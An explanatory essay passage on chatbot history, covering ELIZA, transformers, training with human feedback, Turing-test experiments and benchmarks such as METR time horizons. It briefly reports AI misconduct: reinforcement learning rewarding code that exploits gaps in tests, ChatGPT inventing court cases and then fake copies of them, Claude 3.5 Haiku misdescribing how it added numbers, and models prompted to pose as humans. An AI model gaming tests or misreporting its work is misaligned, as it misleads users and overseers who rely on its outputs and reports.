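The program logged sentences for which it had no specific reply, and a person then wrote replies to the most common ones. What people typed roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common sentence turns up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If people typed a million different sentences with these frequencies, specific replies to the top 200 would cover 41% of everything typed, and replies to the top 40,000 would cover 78%. Writing another 40,000 would add only about 5 percentage points. Writing replies by hand is therefore practical for common remarks but not for unusual ones, which often require some thought to answer.

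Wallace wrote of this use of the web, "If there was any significant innovation after ELIZA, it was this." The critics are largely right about the script-based programs. PARRY's moods and A.L.I.C.E.'s chained patterns were real additions, but the basic technique hardly changed from 1966 until about 2014. A person still had to anticipate each kind of input and write a reply.

### Learning to reply from film subtitles

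Vinyals and Le (2015), two Google researchers, replaced handwritten replies with a neural network in *A Neural Conversational Model*. They trained it on 62 million sentences from film subtitles to predict each sentence from the one before it. Others did similar work with short online conversations around the same time.

The network reads a sentence one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time, updating a list of numbers that summarizes the sentence so far. It then produces a reply one token at a time, using each token as input when it computes the next. It stores only its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, rather than a list of replies.

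At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training tries to make the probability of the actual next token as high as possible. The usual measure of error, the loss, is minus the average logarithm of those probabilities:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the network assigned to the first actual token, p₂ is the probability it assigned to the second, and so on. Suppose the text is "The shop shut at six" and the network has processed the first two words.

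| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability given to it | Minus its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop | shut | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The shop shut | at | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The shop shut at | six | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 1.46. If training raises the probability of "shut" to 0.40, the loss drops to 1.00. The training program uses backpropagation to change all the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats this with more text.

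Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity by raising *e* to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 17 means the network is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 17 equally likely tokens. Vinyals and Le's network had a perplexity of 17 on subtitles it had not been trained on. A simpler model, which predicted each word from the previous four, had a perplexity of 28. Adding an early form of attention, the mechanism that later became central to the transformer, made no significant difference.

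The replies were uneven. The network said that a cat has a tail and cannot fly, though nobody had written any rules about cats. It also said that a spider has three legs and that ten minus two is seventy-two. When the researchers asked about its job, it said it was a lawyer, but when they asked what it did, it said it was a doctor. It had no mechanism for keeping its answers consistent, whereas PARRY's character was always a post office clerk.

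Vinyals and Le had four people compare their neural network's answers to 200 questions with those of CleverBot, a popular program they describe as rule-based. At least three judges preferred the network on 97 questions and CleverBot on 60; the rest were ties or disagreements. This was a modest win over a weak opponent, but the network could answer questions that nobody had prepared it for, most of which did not appear in its training data.

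### The transformer

The 2015 network had to compress everything it read into one list of numbers, which could lose details. A transformer keeps separate numbers for each token and uses attention to let later tokens draw directly on any earlier one.

For each token, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query by the key of each available token, number by number, and adds up the results to get a score for each available token. It scales these scores and converts them into weights that add up to 1, with higher scores getting larger weights, then uses the weights to take an average of the values. Suppose that, at the word "feared" in Winograd's sentence, the scaled scores are 2 for "councilmen" and 0 for "women". If these were the only two words, the weights would be about 88% and 12%, so the new numbers for "feared"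 would carry much more information about the councilmen than about the women. Nobody sets these scores by hand, since they depend on parameters that the network learns while reducing its loss. A large model repeats the calculation many times in successive layers.

Pretraining, which means training on a very large body of text, uses the same loss as the example above. It involves no labels or rules for particular subjects. A network can reduce its loss by learning anything that helps to predict text, including grammar, facts and patterns of argument. This removed SHRDLU's bottleneck, because people no longer had to write down the knowledge for each subject.

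Language models fail in a new way. They can produce a plausible sentence about almost anything, whether or not it is true, whereas ELIZA rarely stated facts and SHRDLU reported words it didn't recognize. The Communications of the ACM column recounts how the lawyer Steven Schwartz submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the opposing lawyers challenged the citations, Schwartz asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions, and it invented those too.

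### Training after pretraining

After pretraining, a network continues text rather than answering questions, so it may follow a user's question with more questions, as though completing an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on sample answers written by people. Then they show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers to match these choices. If the scores are *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + *e*^(*b*−*a*)), so scores of 2 and 1 mean a 73% chance. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for departing too far from its behavior before this step.

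In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But people may also prefer an answer because it is confident or agrees with them, so training on their preferences can strengthen the ELIZA effect.

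Reinforcement learning on checkable answers avoids the problem by replacing human judges with a test. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, and a program checks the final answer or runs the code. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below it. Training makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely, in proportion to these differences.

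The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025) that this method raised a model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. During this stage, the model learned from its own attempts and had no worked solutions to copy. The method works best on verifiable tasks, whose results someone can check quickly and reliably. But it can reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, or code that exploits a gap in the tests.

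An agent is a model that can use tools. The model writes a command in an agreed format, such as a search request, and an ordinary program runs it and adds the result to the text. The model reads the result and writes the next command. An agent could have searched for Schwartz's cases and found that they didn't exist, but the ChatGPT he used couldn't search. Long tasks remain difficult because errors build up. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance of getting all 100 steps right is only 37%. Agents do better than this when they can test their work and fix mistakes.

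### One sentence through both programs

Suppose a user types "I need some milk, but the shop shuts at six and it is already seven." ELIZA finds the keyword "I" and discards everything after the comma. Under the rule Wallace describes, it answers any sentence that begins "I need some" with the same question, filling in what the user needs. Here it prints WHAT WOULD IT MEAN TO YOU IF YOU GOT SOME MILK.

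A language model turns the whole sentence into tokens, and every token, including "six" and "seven", affects the probabilities for the first token of the reply. A current chatbot will usually suggest a shop that stays open later or a substitute for milk. If the user changes "seven" to "five", ELIZA gives the same reply because it has discarded that part of the sentence, while a chatbot can point out that there is still an hour left before the shop closes.

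The user can also ask the chatbot to translate the sentence into French or to write a note asking a neighbor for milk. The same parameters handle all these requests, although nobody wrote a script for any of them. DOCTOR would need new rules for each request, and translation would require something close to a new program.

In *Stop talking about Eliza*, a Blaze Media opinion piece, Ars Technica co-founder Jon Stokes argues that ELIZA was an evolutionary dead end and a different kind of software from a neural network. He is right, but the real difference is that language models learn from text. He instead says that ELIZA is deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, while language models involve chance. Chance does not separate the two kinds of software, because a language model can run without it by always picking the most likely token, as Vinyals and Le's network could,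 and an early A.L.I.C.E. chose its opening lines at random.

### Whether it is still only imitation

A critic can accept all this and still call language models imitators. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called them "stochastic parrots". Pretraining rewards a network for producing what a person would have written next, so its output will resemble that of someone who understands, whether or not the network has anything like understanding. In this argument, the resemblance is therefore poor evidence of understanding, and the invented court cases and wrong answers to variants of the Monty Hall problem are mistakes to expect from a program that has learned how answers sound. The Communications of the ACM column adds that writing one likely word after another makes new ideas and insights improbable.

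The argument is right that fluency proves little, but a program's training objective alone doesn't show how the program works. A program trained to predict text can reduce its errors by memorizing the text or by working out the situation the text describes. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out which it does.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, without showing it the board or the rules. It learned to make legal moves almost every time. They also chose one of the four possible first moves and removed every game that began with it from training. The network still made legal moves in those games, so it could not have been relying on memorized games. From the network's internal numbers, they could read off which squares were empty and which player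 occupied the others. When they changed those numbers to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. This last result matters most because it shows that the network was using its representation of the board to predict moves.

Othello is a small, tidy world, rather like SHRDLU's blocks. But *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar, simpler case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chatbot model from the AI company Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The researchers found internal activity that represented Texas, an intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with activity that represented California, the answer changed to Sacramento. A program that had only stored the question with its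 answer would not have switched answers like this.

A second reply is that models have produced new results that others can check. In 2026 language models found proofs for mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and proof-checking programs confirmed every step. The models could not have copied those proofs, because nobody had written them. They may have combined ideas from existing work, but human mathematicians do that too. Training also no longer rewards only imitation, since reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards correct answers whatever method the model uses.

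The claim that today's language models work by trickery is false as a general description, because they can draw correct conclusions in cases unlike their training text. Searle's objection stands, because he would say that a network with an accurate internal representation of a game board is still only manipulating symbols. The narrower charge that models sometimes only recite also stands, because a model may reason on one question and recite on the next, and the two kinds of answer can read exactly alike.

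Asking a model how it reached its answer is not a reliable way to find out. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

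## What conversation tests show

The argument that chatbots today fool people as ELIZA did in 1966 is partly about how people react, so experiments with people can test it. Weizenbaum planned such an experiment but never ran it. Other researchers have run many since 1972, most based on a game that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with one that an experiment could settle. In the first version of his game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man pretends to be a woman, and the interrogator has to say which of them is the woman. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the usual modern form, known as the Turing test, a person and a machine both try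 to convince the interrogator that they are human. Turing thought the game would be a broad test of intelligence because the interrogator can ask about anything, from chess to poetry.

Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast and not part of the test, although people often treat fooling 30% of judges as the pass mark.

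The meaning of a score depends on the test's format. An interrogator who must decide which of two partners is human will pick the machine half the time by guessing, so a machine that scores 50% is indistinguishable from a person to those judges. Many experimenters use a simpler version with one partner, who may be a person or a machine. A suspicious judge can then call everyone a machine, so the machine's score means little without the score for real people. The largest experiment of this kind was Human or Not, an online game with over 1.5 million players and two-minute chats. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games, but in 60% of games with a program.

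### Psychiatrists and PARRY

Perhaps the first controlled experiment modelled on Turing's game used PARRY, Colby's imitation of a paranoid patient. In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (1972), Colby and Hilf had eight psychiatrists interview a real patient and PARRY by teletype, without telling them that one was a program. Colby and Hilf then sent paired transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which was the patient. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right, as were 32 of the 67 computer scientists who answered the same question.

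In the two interviews printed with the report, the patient says the Hell's Angels have a contract out for his death. PARRY says people get on its nerves and stare at it. When the doctor asks why they stare, it replies "What about my looks?", which makes little sense as an answer but sounds suitably suspicious.

Psychiatrists in the trial were right 51% of the time, and with so few replies their true rate could have been anywhere from 36% to 67%. History of Information, a reference website, mistakenly gives their result as 48%, which was the computer scientists' result. The judges could not ask their own questions, and Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing did the interviewing. In a later trial, ten psychiatrists questioned both PARRY and a patient themselves, and five identified PARRY correctly, but ten judges are too few for a firm conclusion.

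PARRY's role was a more basic problem, because judges can't use a bad reply as evidence of a program if the character's oddness excuses any reply. Weizenbaum responded to the trial with a parody announcing a model of an autistic patient that "responds exactly as does an autistic patient — that is, not at all". He added that it could run on a typewriter with no computer attached. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, named the trick of using such a character "PARRY's finesse".

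### The Loebner Prize

Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, had seen the trick win a contest. He was a referee at the first competition for an annual prize that Hugh Loebner had set up for the most humanlike program, held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. The organizers knew that no program could pass an unrestricted Turing test, so they gave each program and each person a single topic. Judges had to keep to that topic and converse naturally, without "trickery or guile".

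Ten members of the public acted as judges. Equipment failures eliminated two of the four human participants, leaving six programs and two people. Each conversation lasted about seven minutes. The judges ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people.

The $1,500 prize went to Joseph Weintraub's program, which half the judges had classed as human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation". When a judge said he was ready for some fun and asked for a joke, the program remarked on the weather and then asked why he needed to tell it that he was ready for some fun. ELIZA had used the same technique 25 years earlier, swapping the pronouns in a user's sentence and returning it. Shieber pointed out that a program with this topic can hardly fail, because nonsense counts as whimsy.

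The rules also made Weintraub's program harder to expose. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask it, he suggested typing gibberish to see whether it came back later, or repeating questions. The ban on trickery ruled out both. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a human answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know so much about him. Shieber concluded that the contest rewarded shallow tricks and had no clear scientific purpose. The organizers later dropped the restriction on topics, but according to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the 1998 winner still relied on a character, a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island.

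Loebner defended his prize as a way to measure the state of the art. Robert Epstein, the psychologist who organized the first contest, used it that way when he concluded that "little progress has been made in the last twenty-five years", meaning since ELIZA. Shieber replied by imagining a yearly prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the wing, so everyone else builds bigger springs, and after 25 years the head of the committee announces that there has been little progress. Meanwhile, Leonardo da Vinci has been studying anatomy and bird flight, but none of that work affects the contest results.

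The analogy shows only that Epstein's evidence could not settle whether AI had advanced by 1991. Nearly all the entrants were amateurs, so he had measured what amateurs could do with ELIZA's methods. The contest ended in 2020 without anyone winning the $100,000 that Loebner offered for a program that judges could not tell from a person. The neural networks behind ChatGPT, which was released two years later, came from research outside the contest.

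### Eugene Goostman

In *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), the University of Reading announced that a program had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reported that it convinced 10 of 30 judges in five-minute chats. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) gives the pass mark as more than 30%, so the program would have failed if it had convinced one fewer judge.

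The threshold came from Turing's forecast, and a score of 33% means that two thirds of the judges were right. With only 30 judges, the program's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 51%, a range that includes ELIZA's scores in later five-minute tests. The character also excused poor answers, as PARRY's had, since judges would expect a 13-year-old writing in a foreign language to misunderstand some questions and know little about many subjects. Vladimir Veselov, who led the team that built the program, said in RUSSOFT's *Did 'Eugene Goostman' Pass the Turing Test?* (2014) that it "simply imitates a human" and doesn't answer trick questions.

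### ELIZA as a baseline

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, improved on these contests by including a modern version of ELIZA based on the DOCTOR script. When judges take a program for human 50% of the time, they might only be guessing or easily fooled. Neither explanation is enough if the same judges usually recognize ELIZA as a program.

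| Study | Format | ELIZA taken for human | Language models taken for human | People taken for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One partner, up to 5 minutes | 22% | GPT-3.5 20%, GPT-4 50% (best prompts) | 66% |
| 2024 | One partner, 5 minutes | 22% | GPT-3.5 50%, GPT-4 54% | 67% |
| 2025 | Person and program together, 5 minutes | 23% | Llama 3.1 56%, GPT-4.5 73% (with persona) | 77% against ELIZA, 27% against GPT-4.5 |
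| 2026 | Person and program together, 15 minutes | 17% | Llama 3.1 56%, GPT-5 59% (with persona) | 83% against ELIZA, 41% against GPT-5 |

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) recruited volunteers through social media and analyzed 4,730 games. They wrote many prompts, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. GPT-4 was judged human in 6% of games with the worst prompt and 50% with the best, where they told it to be young, casual, sloppy at spelling and "pretty bad at math".

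ELIZA's narrow win over GPT-3.5 in this study is weak evidence that AI has stood still. The gap between 22% of 171 games and 20% of 79 is small enough to be chance, although ELIZA also did better than GPT-3.5 with each of the other prompts. Jones and Bergen suggest that GPT-3.5 gave itself away by being wordy and helpful, as people had come to expect of a chatbot. ELIZA was terse and stated no facts that could be wrong. Some interrogators compared it with current AI models, which nobody could have done in 1966, and decided that it was "too bad" to be one and must be a person being difficult.

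The second study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), randomly assigned 500 paid participants to their roles. ELIZA's score stayed at 22%, but GPT-3.5's rose to 50%. The prompt was a lightly edited copy of the best one from 2023, with which GPT-3.5 had fooled people in only about 4 of 28 games. It isn't clear how much of the rise came from the edits, the new participants or the small number of earlier games. GPT-3.5's score in either study is therefore a poor guide to its ability.

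### When people lost to the machine

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, moved to the harder format, in which an interrogator talks to a person and a program side by side and must pick the person. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers, took turns questioning and being questioned over 1,023 games. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games. The undergraduates did slightly better, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life, but GPT-4.5 still fooled them in 69% of games.

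The models were newer than those in the earlier studies, but much of the difference in scores came from the prompt. The persona prompt described an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When GPT-4.5 was given only the game's background information and the goal of convincing the interrogator it was human, its score fell to 36%, and it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so on their own.

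A machine can beat people at seeming human because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a person and of an AI. Nobody had coached the human witnesses to match the interrogators' idea of a person. Jones and Bergen note that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had received the same instruction to play an introverted 19-year-old.

### Longer conversations, and one in Finnish

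Five minutes allowed only about eight messages. The journal version of the study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a replication with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 took its place and scored 59%. ELIZA and Llama 3.1 each scored about ten points lower than they had with online workers in the five-minute games, though chance could account for both drops. Even with the extra time, interrogators could not reliably pick out the language models.

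Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish to be harder for a model because there is less Finnish text to train on. In May 2026, they had 36 people each question a person and ChatGPT 5.2 in games of 30 to 100 minutes. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong, and 3 were undecided. Colloquial Finnish misled many of them. In 23 exchanges, judges cited it as their reason for thinking a reply was human, and they were right in only 2.

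The Finnish model wrote its own persona prompt after the researchers described the experiment and asked for one. This partly answers Bergen's point, since the model could work out how to appear human when asked directly. But the result is less certain than the American ones because the study had no ELIZA for comparison and few judges, and the program gave the model the length of the person's answer so that the model could match it.

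### What the judges were judging

In each of the American studies, the same pool of judges usually recognized ELIZA as a machine but often mistook the best language models for humans. This is good evidence of a real change in conversational ability, and the ELIZA effect can't explain the difference. Comparisons between studies are less reliable because the format, the participants and people's expectations of AI all changed.

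A program can pass the test even if its conversation differs from a person's. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave machine judges 557 pairs of conversations from the 2025 study. The original interrogators had been right about 55% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, got 78% right, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in wording, got 89%. The machine judges were newer than the models they were judging and may have seen similar text in training, but there were evidently differences that people missed. GPTZero did worst on ELIZA, at 59%, because ELIZA's wording is nothing like a language model's.

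A high score is also poor evidence of general ability, because most judges don't test for it. In the 2025 study, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts were that a witness was human because it didn't know something any AI should know. A model that can prove theorems has to hide that ability in order to pass. Similarly, Clay might have done better in 1991 if she had known less about Shakespeare.

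Nor can the test show Searle that a program has a mind, since his Chinese room would pass in any format.

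## How capability is measured over time

Interrogators in a Turing test mostly make small talk, so researchers measure what a system can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. This works well for comparing two systems built in the same year. Systems built several years apart are harder to compare, because a test hard enough to challenge the later one is usually far too hard for the earlier one. Anyone who says that progress is levelling off or exponential relies on some method of comparing them despite this difficulty.

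### One exam, from 8% to 74%

For several years, researchers commonly used Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Language models now score above 90% on it, as the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them, as is now the case with this test.

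The same two organizations built Humanity's Last Exam as a harder replacement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says it has 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects, contributed by nearly 1,000 experts who competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The questions require graduate-level or very specialized knowledge, and a quick web search won't answer them. The organizers rejected questions that leading models could already answer.

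When Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the best system scored 8%. By April 2025 the top score was 18.6% on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), a leaderboard that leaves out questions with images. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools.

This is a large advance, though the two end points slightly exaggerate it. The organizers chose questions that existing models got wrong, which lowered the first scores. A new model of equal ability but with different weaknesses would have scored higher. The models in the 2025 paper also had no tools.

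Some of the official answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory that builds AI for science, estimated that published research contradicts the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, but physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and the element is probably a solid at room temperature. The exam's makers also reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

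The filter may have increased the share of wrong answers, because when a question's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail and the question gets through. Errors also limit the score a system can earn by answering correctly. If 18% of the answers were wrong, a system that got everything right would score only 82%, and one at 74% would have much less room to improve than it seems. A system can match a wrong answer only by luck, by making the same mistake or by having seen the answer in training.

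The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Better questions make the score more meaningful, but it can't be compared directly with earlier results. Nobody can tell from 68% and 74.2% how much of the difference comes from the models, the tools or the questions.

### Linking one benchmark to the next

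A saturated benchmark is still useful if some systems have taken both it and a harder one, because their scores connect the two. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses this to combine many benchmarks into a single scale. Its formula, as Gregory Lewis (2026) sets it out in the essay *General capability*, is:

score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, a, controls how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

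Solving the formula for a(C − D) gives a(C − D) = ln(score/(1 − score)). If a = 1, a score of 27% gives ln(0.27/0.73), or about −1, so the model is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty. A score of 88% gives ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, so that model is two units above it. The two models are therefore three units apart. If a were 2, the same scores would put them only one and a half units apart.

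The table adds a third model and a second, harder benchmark. The old benchmark has difficulty 0 and the new one has difficulty 4, with a = 1 for both.

| Model | Capability | Score on old benchmark | Score on new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 27% | 1% |
| B | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| C | 5 | 99% | 73% |

On the old benchmark, progress seems to slow sharply, with a gain of 61 points from A to B and then 11 from B to C. On the new benchmark, it seems to speed up, with a gain of 11 points and then 61. On the index, both gains are three units.

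Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores from about 50 benchmarks and 200 models. The typical model has been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. The scale's zero and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch's score for GPT-5 could go from 2.7 to 150 just because Epoch changed the scale. A model at 150 is more capable than one at 100, but that doesn't mean it is 50% more capable.

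### Measuring tasks by the time people take

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a scale with units that people already understand in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" uses 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. It takes eight hours to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

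To get these times, METR had professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt the tasks. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and METR used only the successful ones. When several people succeeded at a task, METR took the geometric mean of their times, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the task counted as two hours long. For tasks without a usable time, researchers estimated the length.

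The models then attempted the same tasks several times each. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is exactly 50%. The slope β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The formula is almost the same as Epoch's, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The important difference is that Epoch estimates difficulty from the models' own scores, while METR bases it on how long people take.

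### GPT-5 as an example

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's results for GPT-5 when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes.

A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and solving the formula for those odds gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h at 137 minutes and the answer at 25, β must be about 0.81. The curve then gives a chance of success for any length of task:

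| Task length for a person | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because the curve is shallow. GPT-5 failed some short tasks and completed some very long ones, so its chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer, and it reaches 80% only on tasks less than a fifth as long as those at 50%. If the curve were steeper, with β = 2, the 80% horizon would be 1 hour 8 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

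The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at roughly half a minute, but the data can't support such an estimate. A main contributor to the 2025 paper, writing for METR (2026), estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty, because otherwise the faults would hide the model's real failure rate.

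The horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often take it for the time an agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can differ greatly from one task to another. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest.

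### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. They noted that the pace might have picked up in 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits a straight line to the logarithms of the new horizons and reports a doubling time of about four months.

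On November 20, 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also warns that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the first set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives the doubling time as about 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year.

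Horizons grew faster than forecasters expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she raised her guess to over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. METR had changed the tasks by then.

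METR also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, says the researchers found none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

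These results matter because both tasks resemble work that AI researchers do, and neither has an answer that a program can check. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has driven much of the recent progress in code and mathematics, but it is harder to use where success is vague or takes months to confirm, as when a scientist chooses what to study next. A score of zero is worse if METR's staff would often find a colleague's proposal useful than if they rarely would. Two tasks are too few to show how quickly judgment is improving, but they do show that nobody can infer a model's ability at open-ended research from its time horizon on software.

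### How far the tasks resemble work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need little background, and a program can score nearly all the tasks used to calculate the published horizons. Few jobs have all these features. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. The objection that the tasks are unlike real jobs therefore applies more to how long the horizon is than to how fast it grows. Kwa and colleagues accept that it could still be growing more slowly on the full range of work that software engineers do.

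How long a task takes also depends on who does it. Contractors given problems from METR's own software took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

Time horizons vary greatly between subjects. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, mathematics contests and programming, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models were poor at interpreting what they saw. In January 2026 the METR author estimated that one Claude model had a horizon of about two minutes for making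 coffee in the real world. A model has no single time horizon, so a long one in software is weak evidence of general ability.

Company data raise the same doubt. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times Google's.

### Too few long tasks

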